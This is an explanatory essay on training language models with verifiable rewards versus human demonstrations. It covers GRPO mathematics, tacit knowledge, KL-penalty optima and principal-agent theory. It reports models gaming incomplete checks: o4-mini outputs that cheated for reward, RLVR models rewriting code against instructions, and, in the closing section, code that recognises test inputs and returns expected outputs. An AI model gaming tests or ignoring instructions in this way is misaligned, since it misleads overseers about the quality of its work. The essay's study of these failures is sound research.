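# What human demonstrations convey that verifiable rewards leave out

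## Two training signals: automatic checks and human examples

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picking a token, and repeating. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of existing text. They then train it to do useful work, such as answering questions or repairing software, in a phase called post-training. Post-training can use automatic checks of the model's output, such as running the tests that come with a piece of code. It can also use examples of people doing the same work.

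Training on automatic checks had its first big successes with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, released in late 2024 and early 2025. The rest of the industry soon followed, and Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, now describes reinforcement learning as an essential part of how developers build leading models. But a check measures only what somebody programmed it to measure, so code can pass every test and still be hard to maintain. It is unclear whether heavy training on checks damages the qualities they omit, and whether human examples can restore them.

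### The two objectives

Researchers call a model trained this way a policy, meaning a probability distribution over whole outputs for a given task. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses π(y | x) for the probability that the model produces output y in response to task x. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the successive tokens in y.

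A verifier is a program that determines whether an output counts as correct. Lambert gives two small examples. In the first, a model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20. It writes out its working and puts the final answer in a box, and the verifier compares the boxed number with 77. In the second, the model writes a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, and the verifier runs it on 0, 1 and 10 and checks that it returns 0, 1 and 55. The reward is 1 if the output passes and 0 otherwise. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. The model attempts tasks, and training makes attempts like the ones that passed more likely.

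Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs no verifier. It works from demonstrations, meaning recorded examples of a person doing the task, and trains the model to predict each demonstration token by token. Side by side, the objectives are:

SFT: maximise over θ the average of log πθ(h | x), for pairs (x, h) from D

RLVR: maximise over θ the average of v(x, y) − β · log[πθ(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], for tasks x from D and outputs y from πθ

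θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and πθ for the policy they produce. D is the training set, h is the human's output, and v(x, y) is the verifier's score, either 1 or 0. The remaining term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a reference model π₀, usually the model as it was before this stage. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, and some developers remove the penalty by setting β to zero.

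SFT trains the model on outputs written by people. Its objective, log πθ(h | x), is a sum with one term per token, so the model is trained on every detail of the person's output, including the variable names as well as the idea behind a fix. In RLVR, the model generates the outputs itself and receives a single reward for each one. This requires no worked solutions from people, and the model can become better than the people it might otherwise have copied. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning between tags. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, above the human competitors' average.

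### Eight attempts at one bug

An algorithm has to turn the RLVR objective into changes in θ. The usual choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model attempts the same task several times. To get each attempt's advantage, GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from the attempt's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

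Suppose a model makes eight attempts at repairing a bug and five pass. The mean reward is 5/8 = 0.625 and the standard deviation is √(5 × 3)/8 ≈ 0.484. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so each pass gets (1 − 0.625)/0.484 ≈ +0.77 and each failure gets (0 − 0.625)/0.484 ≈ −1.29. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that a pass gets √((1 − p)/p) when a fraction p of attempts succeed. Rarer successes therefore count for more, and a lone pass among eight would get +2.65. But all passes in the same group get the same figure, which GRPO applies to every token of the attempt, so a terse fix and a sprawling one would both get +0.77 here.

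*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) reduces the whole reward-driven update to one expression, σ(s̄₊ − s̄₋), where σ is the standard deviation, 0.484 in the example. Each attempt has a direction in which moving θ would make that attempt more probable; s̄₊ is the average of those directions over the passes, and s̄₋ is the average over the failures. Because the passes enter only as an average, no term compares one pass with another. When all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, σ is zero and so is the update. Eight passes that are all bloated rewrites therefore give the model no push towards anything tidier. Bay and Yearick put the share of all-pass and all-fail groups at 44% on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates.

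Variants of GRPO change these numbers, but the passes still tie. Dr. GRPO skips the division, so the five passes get +0.375 each and the failures −0.625, and DAPO discards groups whose attempts all pass or all fail. The tie has two small exceptions. The original formula spreads an attempt's weight over its tokens, so each token of a long pass counts for less, and the KL penalty favours passes that were already probable under the reference model. Neither effect depends on whether a colleague could read the result.

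### Two patches that pass the same tests

The function below should add up a shop's sales from one day to another, including both days. Python's `range` stops one short of its second argument, so the total leaves out the last day.

```python
def total_sales(sales, first_day, last_day):
    """Add up sales from first_day to last_day, both included."""
    total = 0
    for day in range(first_day, last_day):
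        total += sales[day]
    return total
```

Say that sales on days 0 to 3 were 10, 20, 30 and 40. Three tests require 100 for days 0 to 3, 50 for days 1 to 2, and 30 for day 2 alone. The buggy function returns 60, 20 and 0. One patch changes a single line:

```python
    for day in range(first_day, last_day + 1):
```

Another patch replaces the whole body:

```python
    if not isinstance(sales, (list, tuple)):
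        raise TypeError("sales must be a list or a tuple")
    if first_day > last_day:
        first_day, last_day = last_day, first_day
    window = sales[first_day:last_day + 1]
    return float(sum(amount for amount in window if amount is not None))
```

The one-line patch and the rewrite both pass all three tests, so v = 1 for both and GRPO gives them equal credit. But they behave differently on inputs the tests don't cover. If someone asks for days 2 to 9 of this four-day record, the one-line patch stops with an error, as the original did, while the rewrite returns 70.0 as though the record were complete. Someone might want that behavior, but nobody asked for it, and a reviewer has to read six new lines to discover it.

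Suppose 95 out of 100 human fixes for this kind of bug change only a line or two. SFT on those fixes raises the probability of small fixes and, because probabilities sum to one, lowers the probability of rewrites, even though nobody wrote a rule about patch size. But SFT runs no tests, so a model can learn to make small fixes without learning to make correct ones. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained on 22,000 buggy competition programs with human fixes. The RLVR model passed more tests but tended to rewrite programs from scratch, while the SFT model made small edits that were often wrong. In one sample, the SFT model corrected a mistaken exponent operator but left alone a line that stores the result of Python's in-place sort, which is always `None`, so the program would still crash.

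*When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) gives a real example more extreme than the shop one. A one-line patch for an off-by-one bug passes all five tests, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60 in a patch that passed the same five. Three experienced developers also compared 100 pairs of passing patches for ease of review. When a majority favored one patch, it was the one with less excess change 94.8% of the time. Size is still a proxy, and when Zhu and colleagues audited passing patches with large excess changes, about 18% of the cases they could settle were legitimate alternative fixes.

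### Demonstrations and their neighbours

Other kinds of training data, such as preference comparisons, resemble demonstrations but carry different information. In a preference comparison, a person picks the better of two outputs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used labellers' own answers for SFT and their comparisons of model outputs to train a separate model to predict which answer people would prefer. Comparing is often easier than writing an ideal answer, as Liu and colleagues point out. But if all eight attempts at the shop bug are rewrites, a person comparing them can only pick the least bad one, while a demonstration can show the one-line fix.

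A rubric is a written list of weighted criteria, and the reward is the weight of the criteria the output meets divided by the total weight. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give essential criteria a weight of 1.0 and important ones 0.7. If "passes the tests" is essential and "leaves unrelated lines alone" is important, the one-line patch scores 1 and the rewrite scores 1/1.7, or 0.59. The rubric separates the two only if someone thought to include the second criterion.

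Distillation trains one model on another model's outputs. The procedure is the same as SFT on human work, and papers often call these examples demonstrations too, but the trained model learns the other model's habits. A model trained on GPT-5.4's 60-line patch would learn to write 60-line patches. In one experiment by Damani and colleagues, on arithmetic puzzles, the examples came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and a tenth of them earned the reward by cheating.

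### Style, judgment and norms of good practice

A verifier does not measure several kinds of qualities that make work good, which are its omitted qualities. One is style, which covers both the form of equally correct outputs and the variety among them. For example, DeepSeek-AI found that R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning, which could still end in a correct answer.

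Judgment here means weighing considerations in a particular case where no stated rule settles the answer. A programmer repairing the shop function might notice that it would also crash on a day with no entry. Whether to fix that too, mention it, or leave it alone depends on who uses the function and whether they would rather have an error or a partial total. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, uses the word in nearly the opposite sense. Verma says RLVR teaches "judgment" against a program, by which Verma means getting the answer the program accepts.

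A norm of good practice is a standard that practitioners hold one another to, whether or not breaking it changes the result. Programmers expect a bug fix to leave unrelated lines alone so that a reviewer can see what changed. Colleagues may criticize someone who breaks this norm even if the program works perfectly. The categories overlap, since the size of a patch is also a matter of form.

### The argument for demonstrations, and its rival

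The case for training on human examples as well as checks has five premises:

1. Some qualities of good work are missing from the check.
2. Training on the check damages them.
3. Demonstrations carry them.
4. A model can learn them from demonstrations.
5. It can do so without losing what the check taught.

The two patches nearly establish the first premise for code. The second is less obvious than it looks. Mroueh derives the policy that GRPO would reach if it solved its objective perfectly at each round, including the KL penalty. That policy multiplies the reference probability of every passing output by the same factor, so in theory the mix of small fixes and rewrites among passing outputs stays the same. Real training takes rough steps from small samples, often without the penalty, so it could damage that mix, but showing that it does would take experiments. The third premise can hold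 while the fourth fails, because a hundred human fixes may plainly show a quality while the model learns something shallower that accompanies it. The reason to doubt the fifth is that Damani and colleagues' SFT model made edits that were small but wrong.

Someone who holds the rival view can accept the first two premises and still see no need for demonstrations, because a developer can ask for a missing quality in the prompt or add it to the score. Zhu and colleagues asked frontier models to fix a function, then added a clause telling them to keep as much of the original code as possible. Averaged over 50 model settings, the excess change (roughly, the share of the function altered beyond the smallest known repair) fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points. That is a good improvement for one clause, though two thirds of the excess remained. Damani and colleagues'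 training prompt also told the model to correct the code and not rewrite it from scratch, but the RLVR model rewrote it anyway, probably because the reward was the same whether or not it complied.

To stop the language mixing, DeepSeek-AI scored outputs by the proportion of words in the intended language and used that score as an additional reward, accepting a slight loss in performance. They had also begun the new model's training with thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, so we can't tell from the result which remedy worked. Such scores can help even where a verifier already exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes some that penalise spurious steps in mathematical reasoning which a right-or-wrong reward would let through. Both requests and scores depend on someone naming the quality first. Language and patch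 size are easy to name, but practitioners may be able to show other qualities that they can't put into words.

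## Tacit knowledge: skills that experts cannot fully state

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person shows in doing something but can't, or doesn't, put fully into words. For example, a programmer can often see at a glance that a patch is clumsy but struggle to explain why. If nobody can put a quality into words, it seems nobody can program a check for it either, so the first premise would hold however much effort developers put into their checks. But a quality that people can't state poses a different problem from one they simply haven't stated, and many standard examples mix the two.

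### Knowing how and knowing that

In a 1945 lecture and then in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. Someone can know every fact in a cycling manual and still be unable to ride a bicycle. Ryle argued against the view that acting intelligently means first consulting some truth or rule and then applying it.

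Ryle's main argument against this view is a regress. If every intelligent action required considering a rule first, people would also have to consider that rule intelligently, since they can pick an irrelevant rule or misapply a good one. That would require a further rule about choosing and applying rules, then another for that one, and nobody would ever get started. Hertzberg (2023) gives an everyday example in *Acting Automatically*. To follow an instruction manual, you need to know what a screwdriver is and how to use it, and instructions for that would need instructions of their own. So people must exercise some skills without instructions. Ryle called knowing how "logically prior" to knowing that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*.

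Some later philosophers reply that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is true. On their view, a cyclist knows that a certain way of moving is a way to ride a bicycle. Even if they are right, the cyclist may be able to convey this knowledge only by riding. A more important limit of the regress argument is that it shows only that people don't get all their skill from consulting rules. Somebody else might still be able to write a rule that describes what they do.

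### Polanyi's apprentices

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that skilled people follow rules they don't know they are following. He called the rules they can state "maxims." In a passage from *Personal Knowledge* (1958) quoted in Brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2020), he says that maxims can guide someone who already has practical knowledge of the art but can't replace that knowledge. For example, "Keep functions short" helps a programmer who can already tell when splitting a function would make it harder to follow.

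In another passage, reprinted in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, Polanyi writes that an apprentice who watches and copies a master absorbs the rules of the craft without noticing, including some the master couldn't state. He adds that the apprentice has to imitate somewhat uncritically, because neither can say which parts of the performance matter. SFT is similarly uncritical, since it trains the model on every token of a demonstration.

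Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* as "we can know more than we can tell". *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) gives several examples. People recognise a familiar face among a million and usually can't say how. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can make out the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle by memorising the rule that a cyclist who tilts by an angle α at speed v must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α.

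Polanyi also cites a 1949 experiment in which Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, so they had learned the pattern from examples, but they couldn't identify the syllables when asked.

### The laser that nobody built from papers

Written instructions weren't enough for scientists trying to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. For *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and at five North American laboratories involved in passing the technique to Britain. Nobody he interviewed had succeeded using only written sources, including preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Those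 who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had gained experience through a staff exchange. In two cases, scientists described failing to learn from someone who knew all the details but had never built the laser.

One detail missing from the circuit diagrams was that the wire from the capacitor to the laser's top electrode had to be short. Collins and Thorne (2026) explain in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that builders working from the diagrams would naturally put the capacitor, which was the size of a car battery, on the bench. The wire was then too long, and the laser failed. Groups with a working device mounted the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode. Newcomers who copied the frame got a short wire, and perhaps a working laser, without knowing that the wire's inductance (its opposition to sudden changes in current)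 mattered.

Secrecy explains part of the result. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article shows you have done it, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some of the advice that laboratories did share was unnecessary. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried this could not overcome the difficulties. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and a third used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

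*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critique of Collins's work, questions whether keeping the wire short counted as knowledge, since the people copying it weren't responding to its length. For training a model, it matters more that copying preserved the short wire, though it would have preserved the pointless precision too.

### What text and code can contain

*Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010) divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds. Most real skills involve all three, so it is useful to ask which parts of a skill a written demonstration could convey.

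Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if someone made the effort. They may leave it unsaid because they want to keep it secret or because they don't realize a newcomer needs to be told. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins calls it tacit "for no deep reason" and says that a lot of what the laser builders knew was of this kind.

A later case shows that the missing knowledge can be trivial. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes Russian measurements of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat them, and a Glasgow team succeeded only with a Moscow scientist working alongside. The crystal hung from a thread, and a Nature editorial reports that the Western researchers spent years trying lubricants before they realised that one of the Russians sometimes greased the thread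 by running it across the bridge of the nose or behind an ear. One sentence can convey most of this technique, although the editorial presents it as know-how that written instruction can't pass on. The right amount of grease, and the right person to supply it, would still have to be found by trial.

Demonstrations in code can hold relational knowledge very well, because a patch is the finished work itself, whereas the laser papers described a device. Suppose that programmers at a bank always lock the lower-numbered account first when moving money between two accounts. This prevents two simultaneous transfers from each holding the account that the other is waiting for. A newcomer who copies the order gets the protection without knowing the reason, and tests that run one transfer at a time pass whichever account is locked first. The finished code doesn't include the work that led to it, such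 as the files the programmer read and the ideas the programmer dropped.

Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge held in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Text records what a typist typed but not how their fingers found the keys. That information is of no use to a language model, so its absence hardly matters here.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group, and people acquire it by living and talking with its members. Riding a bicycle through traffic requires some of this knowledge. Collins argues that machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgment of how much variation in the finished product is acceptable, which is the judgment a verifier would have to make.

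Collins and Thorne describe a similar judgment among physicists who study gravitational waves. Collins sent several of them a paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. One physicist called it professionally done, with clear figures and well-explained equations, yet all of them chose not to pursue it. Their reasons included an unfamiliar journal, the author's thin record and tacit aspects of the style. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgments largely through conversation in small groups, which language models don't have access to.

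How serious this is depends on the trade. Programmers have many of their arguments over patches in written reviews and mailing lists, so more of their shared standard is probably written down than the physicists' is. Collins and Thorne also claim more broadly that models seem to grow cleverer because people write more or add corrections by hand. That doesn't fit R1-Zero, whose competition score rose through rewards on its own attempts.

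Collins's 1974 paper raises a deeper difficulty, which is that someone who tries to write down the tacit rules for using the symbol "x" in algebra keeps adding exceptions until the rules resemble a list of every past use of "x". Collins says such a list can't guide anyone's future use. A set of demonstrations is also a list of past cases, so on this view it could contain many applications of a collective standard without containing the standard. Yet language models trained on such past uses do use "x" correctly in equations they haven't seen. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in a sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies. Collins's objection may therefore not apply to a model trained on the list, even if it applies to a person reading it.

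### Earlier attempts to write expertise down

Artificial intelligence researchers tried to write expertise down as rules long before language models. In the 1970s they built expert systems, programs that used specialists' knowledge for tasks such as medical diagnosis. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) discussed systems that had reached expert-level performance in scientific and medical inference, which shows that specialists could state a good deal of what they knew.

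Getting experts to state their knowledge was slow. *Learning Linear Causal Models* describes how engineers interviewed or tested experts to find a compact form for what they knew, and traces the term "knowledge bottleneck" for the resulting difficulties to Feigenbaum. Some of these difficulties had nothing to do with tacit knowledge. For many tasks there was no expert to interview, and large collections of rules became inconsistent as engineers added to them piece by piece. The bottleneck is therefore good evidence that writing down expertise takes a lot of work, but weaker evidence that any particular part of it is impossible to write down.

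In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, the economist David Autor named the wider problem after Polanyi: people's tacit knowledge of how the world works often exceeds their explicit understanding. Autor thought this gap predicted much of the history of computerization, because a programmer can't write out a procedure that nobody explicitly understands. He also described a way around it, which was to build machines that infer from human examples the rules that people apply but can't state.

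### From "cannot be stated" to "cannot be checked"

The inference behind the strong version of the first premise runs like this:

1. Experts can't state what makes some work good.
2. To program a check, someone has to state what it should look for.
3. So no program can check for that quality.

Polanyi's cyclist and Collins's laser don't support the first step. The cyclist can't say how to stay upright, but anyone can see whether the cyclist fell. Collins chose the TEA laser partly because it was easy to tell whether one worked. In both cases the method was tacit, but the test of the result was explicit. RLVR suits such cases because a verifier needs a standard for the result, not an account of how to reach it. With enough attempts, a learner rewarded only for a working laser might have found the short wire on its own. The check wasn't missing anything, but a demonstration would still have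 been useful because it would have saved the learner many failed attempts.

The first step needs cases where the standard for the result is tacit, such as the baker's tolerance for an uneven loaf. In these cases, the second step is the weak one. Polanyi wrote that the knowledge students gain from practical classes in identifying rocks, plants and diseases can't be put into words "nor even conveyed by pictures". Software trained on photographs labelled with species names can now identify plants. The experts who labelled the photographs only had to recognise each plant, and the software learned its own way to tell the species apart.

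The same method works for the quality of text. A model trained on people's preference comparisons can score a quality that nobody has defined. It also makes mistakes, and a policy trained to maximize its scores may find outputs that it overrates. A program can therefore check, imperfectly, for a quality that people can't state, but people can't write that check by hand the way they write unit tests and answer-matching checks.

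The argument from tacit knowledge gives developers a reason to collect something besides rules from experts, but not necessarily demonstrations, because the experts' verdicts on other people's work might be enough.

### A patch, an abstraction and a sentence

The preference for a small patch in the shop example was unstated, but programmers can state it, and a program can count the changed lines or compute Zhu and colleagues' measure of excess change. The three tests ignored patch size because whoever wrote them wanted to know whether the totals were right. Deciding whether a larger change was worth making takes more than counting, but the programmer who made it can usually explain why they did.

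A well-chosen abstraction is harder. Suppose the same shop has two functions:

```python
def delivery_charge(weight_kg):
    return 3 + 2 * weight_kg

def return_charge(weight_kg):
    return 3 + 2 * weight_kg
```

A programmer could replace both with a single `parcel_charge` function and every test would still pass. If both charges come from one courier's price list, merging them is an improvement because a price rise then needs only one edit. If the shop sets its own charge for returns and happens to have picked the same figures, someone will have to separate the two again as soon as one changes. Programmers have a maxim to merge code only when it will change for the same reason. It is good advice, but applying it here requires knowing something about the courier. A program that only looks for duplicate lines would recommend merging in either case.

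The reason for the right choice here can be stated in one sentence. But the next abstraction will depend on some other fact, and nobody can list all such facts in advance. A check could instead measure how much work later changes take, though the reward would then come months later. A demonstration shows which choice the programmer made, but a model can learn the reason from it only if the task includes the facts about the courier.

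The best candidate for a quality that experts cannot fully state is what makes a sentence good. A letter might tell a customer, "A duplicate charge was applied to your account and has since been reversed." A better version is "We charged you twice on Monday and have refunded the second payment." Anyone can explain that this version is better because it says who made the mistake and when, and a rubric could include both points. An editor might prefer a third version, "On Monday we charged you twice. We have refunded the second payment," because the short opening sentence admits the mistake directly, and then reject the same construction in the next letter because it sounds curt. If asked for a rule, the editor would add exceptions until it looked like Collins's list of the uses of "x". The editor can still choose between drafts and write the letter, so a developer could train a judge on the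 choices or a policy on the letters without needing the editor to finish the rule.

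## How training on an incomplete check changes what it does not measure

The three tests for the shop function rewarded small and large patches equally, so the second premise needs some mechanism that turns a missing reward into a loss. Three are plausible:

1. Correlation: outputs with the quality pass less often than outputs without it.
2. Competition: the quality and passing both draw on something limited, such as the length of the answer.
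3. Cheating: the model finds a way to pass without doing the task.

Where none of these operates, the theory predicts that training leaves the quality roughly as it was.

### The policy that a KL penalty aims for

Mroueh's result, that every passing output gains by the same factor, follows from a short derivation. For a single task, the RLVR objective is a sum over possible outputs:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · v(y) − β Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

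Since v(y) equals β times the logarithm of exp(v(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / (π₀(y) · exp(v(y)/β))]

The product in the denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to one. Dividing it by its total, Z, gives one:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(v(y)/β) / Z

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The KL divergence in the last line is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when π equals π\*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* interprets this result by treating the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence.

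With a pass/fail reward, exp(v/β) equals exp(1/β) for every passing output. This factor and Z both cancel in the ratio of two passing outputs' probabilities, which leaves the ratio from the reference model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) stress in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this holds for any β. If the reference model gives one correct answer 15 times as often as another, so does the optimum. The objective therefore preserves the reference model's mix of styles among passing outputs, whether that mix is good or bad, so a model that rarely writes tidy patches won't learn to from this objective.

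Suppose 20% of a model's attempts at fixing bugs are rewrites, which pass 90% of the time, and 80% are local edits, which pass 50% of the time. Out of 100 attempts, 18 rewrites and 40 edits pass, so rewrites make up 18/58, or 31%, of the passes before training. The optimum keeps that 31% among passes. As β shrinks, failures become rarer, and the share of rewrites among all outputs approaches 31%. That share is 25.5% at β = 1 and 31% at β = 0.1.

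*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) gives a corresponding formula for a model that still sometimes fails the check. Among policies with an 80% pass rate, the one closest to the reference produces rewrites in 31% of its passes and 5% of its failures, or 26% overall.

A user would see 31 rewrites in every 100 outputs, up from 20, but would also get 69 working edits, up from 40, so it is hard to call the change damage.

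### Five rounds of filtering

Developers can also train on a check by sampling attempts, running SFT on the ones that pass, and repeating. GX-Chen and colleagues mention STaR and RAFT as methods of this kind. In the example, one round gives 31% rewrites, as before. The effect of a second round depends on what the model learned in the first.

If the model learned exactly which outputs pass, every attempt passes, the filter removes nothing, and the share of rewrites stays at 31%. But it may have learned only to rewrite more often. On a fresh batch of bugs, rewrites then still pass 90% of the time and edits 50%, so each round multiplies the odds of a rewrite by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The odds start at 20 to 80, or 0.25, and after five rounds they reach 0.25 × 1.8⁵ ≈ 4.72. Over those rounds, the share of rewrites rises from 20% to 31%, 45%, 59%, 72% and then just over 82%.

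The log odds grow by the same amount each round. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives this kind of linear growth, under idealised learning dynamics, for reinforcement learning that maximises only expected reward.

Which case is closer to real training depends on whether rewarding a good rewrite also encourages bad ones. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, took correct solutions to competition mathematics problems from a 7-billion-parameter model and had another model label each one's method. They then calculated how a training step on one solution would change the probability of another. A step on one solution raised the probability of others using the same method, but had a weak or negative effect on solutions using different methods. All of these solutions were correct, so the experiment doesn't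 show directly that a step on a passing rewrite also promotes failing ones, but it does suggest that solutions sharing a method tend to become more or less likely together.

If styles do move as blocks, so that the model can change only how often it uses each one, the KL penalty protects much less than the 31% figure suggests. Rewriting earns 0.9 on average and editing earns 0.5. Applied to styles instead of single outputs, the same derivation gives odds of rewriting over editing of 0.25 × exp(0.4/β). Rewrites reach 40% at β = 0.4 and 93% at β = 0.1. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that a large enough reward gap relative to β puts nearly all of the probability on one strategy. In their experiments, GRPO runs with a KL penalty eventually collapsed too.

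*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because the optimum gives some probability to everything the reference model could produce. This is true, but that probability can be too small to matter. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the local edits in the example would keep a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷³.

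The outcome could be milder for two reasons. First, training may also improve the edits. If their pass rate rose to 85%, each round of filtering would multiply the odds by only 1.06. Second, small patches may pass more often in some settings, since the pass rate went up slightly when Zhu and colleagues asked models to keep as much of the original code as possible. In those settings, training on the tests would make patches smaller without anyone rewarding small patches.

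### Competition for a contractor's attention

Economists studied the competition mechanism long before language models existed. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they could measure and reward part of the work.

One of their examples is a homeowner who hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. The model makes these assumptions:

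- The contractor's personal cost depends only on total effort, so effort spent on speed makes effort spent on care more costly.
- The contractor will work up to some limit without a bonus, and will divide that work however the homeowner asks.
- A job done with no care at all is worth nothing to the homeowner.

Under these assumptions, the best bonus for finishing on time is zero, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. Without a bonus, the contractor works up to the limit and divides the effort as asked. Any bonus, however small, rewards only speed, so the contractor puts all the effort into speed and none into care.

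The result is less extreme when the two activities only partly displace each other. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a teacher whose students take tests of basic skills, while nobody can measure how well the students learn to think. If the teacher is indifferent to risk, their formula for the best rate of bonus on the tests reduces to

a = B₁ − B₂ · (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the same for thinking skills. C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of effort on thinking skills that the teacher drops for each extra unit spent on basic skills. If both values are 1 and the ratio is 0.5, the best reward rate for basic skills is 0.5. But if teaching the basics makes it easier to teach thinking, the ratio is negative and the best rate is above 1. Rewarding the measured part of a job can therefore improve the unmeasured part.

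### The same problem without wages

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, apply a similar idea to an AI system that optimises the world for an incomplete objective. They describe the world as a list of attributes, all of which a person values, but the system's objective, or proxy, includes only some of them. The attributes share limited resources, so once those are fully used, more of one attribute means less of another. The system keeps optimising until the proxy is as high as possible.

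If such a system settles into a stable state, every attribute missing from the proxy must be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the system could lower one of them a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the person can end up arbitrarily badly off if the missing attributes can fall far enough and, roughly, if any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable.

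Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the system starts with 3, 3, 6.4 and 6.4, for a utility of 18.8, and maximises only the first two. Utility can rise at first, to 20 when all four equal 5. It then falls to 14.1 as revenue and engagement quality approach 7.07 and the other two approach zero. Someone who checked early would conclude that the proxy was working.

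### What a language model has to share

Several of these assumptions don't hold for language models. A model doesn't get tired, and choosing a clear variable name doesn't take attention away from the bug. A pass/fail reward also has a maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof relies on every sacrifice raising the proxy a little further, but once a patch passes, making it harder to read can't raise the reward.

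Competition returns when developers make something scarce, most obviously length. Suppose a developer subtracts 0.001 from the reward for every token to save computing costs. A 50-token explanation of the fix then lowers the reward by 0.05. With β = 0.01, the odds of including that explanation at the optimum are the reference model's odds divided by exp(5), or about 148. A penalty meant to shorten the reasoning may remove the explanations instead. The model's parameters are also a shared resource, since the same parameters produce both bug fixes and letters to customers. Only experiments can settle whether training on one harms the other, as with the sign of the teacher's ratio.

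Some of the economists' remedies apply to model training better than others. Paying a fixed wage is like not training on the check at all, which would give up gains like R1-Zero's. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Similarly, a developer could have one model find the fix and a second model, not trained on the tests, write the patch that a reviewer reads.

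Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a system holds the attributes missing from the proxy at their starting values, any gain on the proxy is a real gain. A KL penalty is a crude attempt at this, because it penalizes overall change in the model without protecting any particular attribute. They also consider letting the person revise the proxy as the system works, which is close to a developer adding criteria to a rubric.

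*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) points out that both models leave out community norms. Employment contracts also leave a lot out, but human workers count it against an action if their community regards it as wrong, whether or not the contract mentions it. The paper argues that AI systems will need to do the same.

### Passing without doing the work

Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a statewide test in order to get a better performance rating. Similarly, a coding model can write a function that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs.

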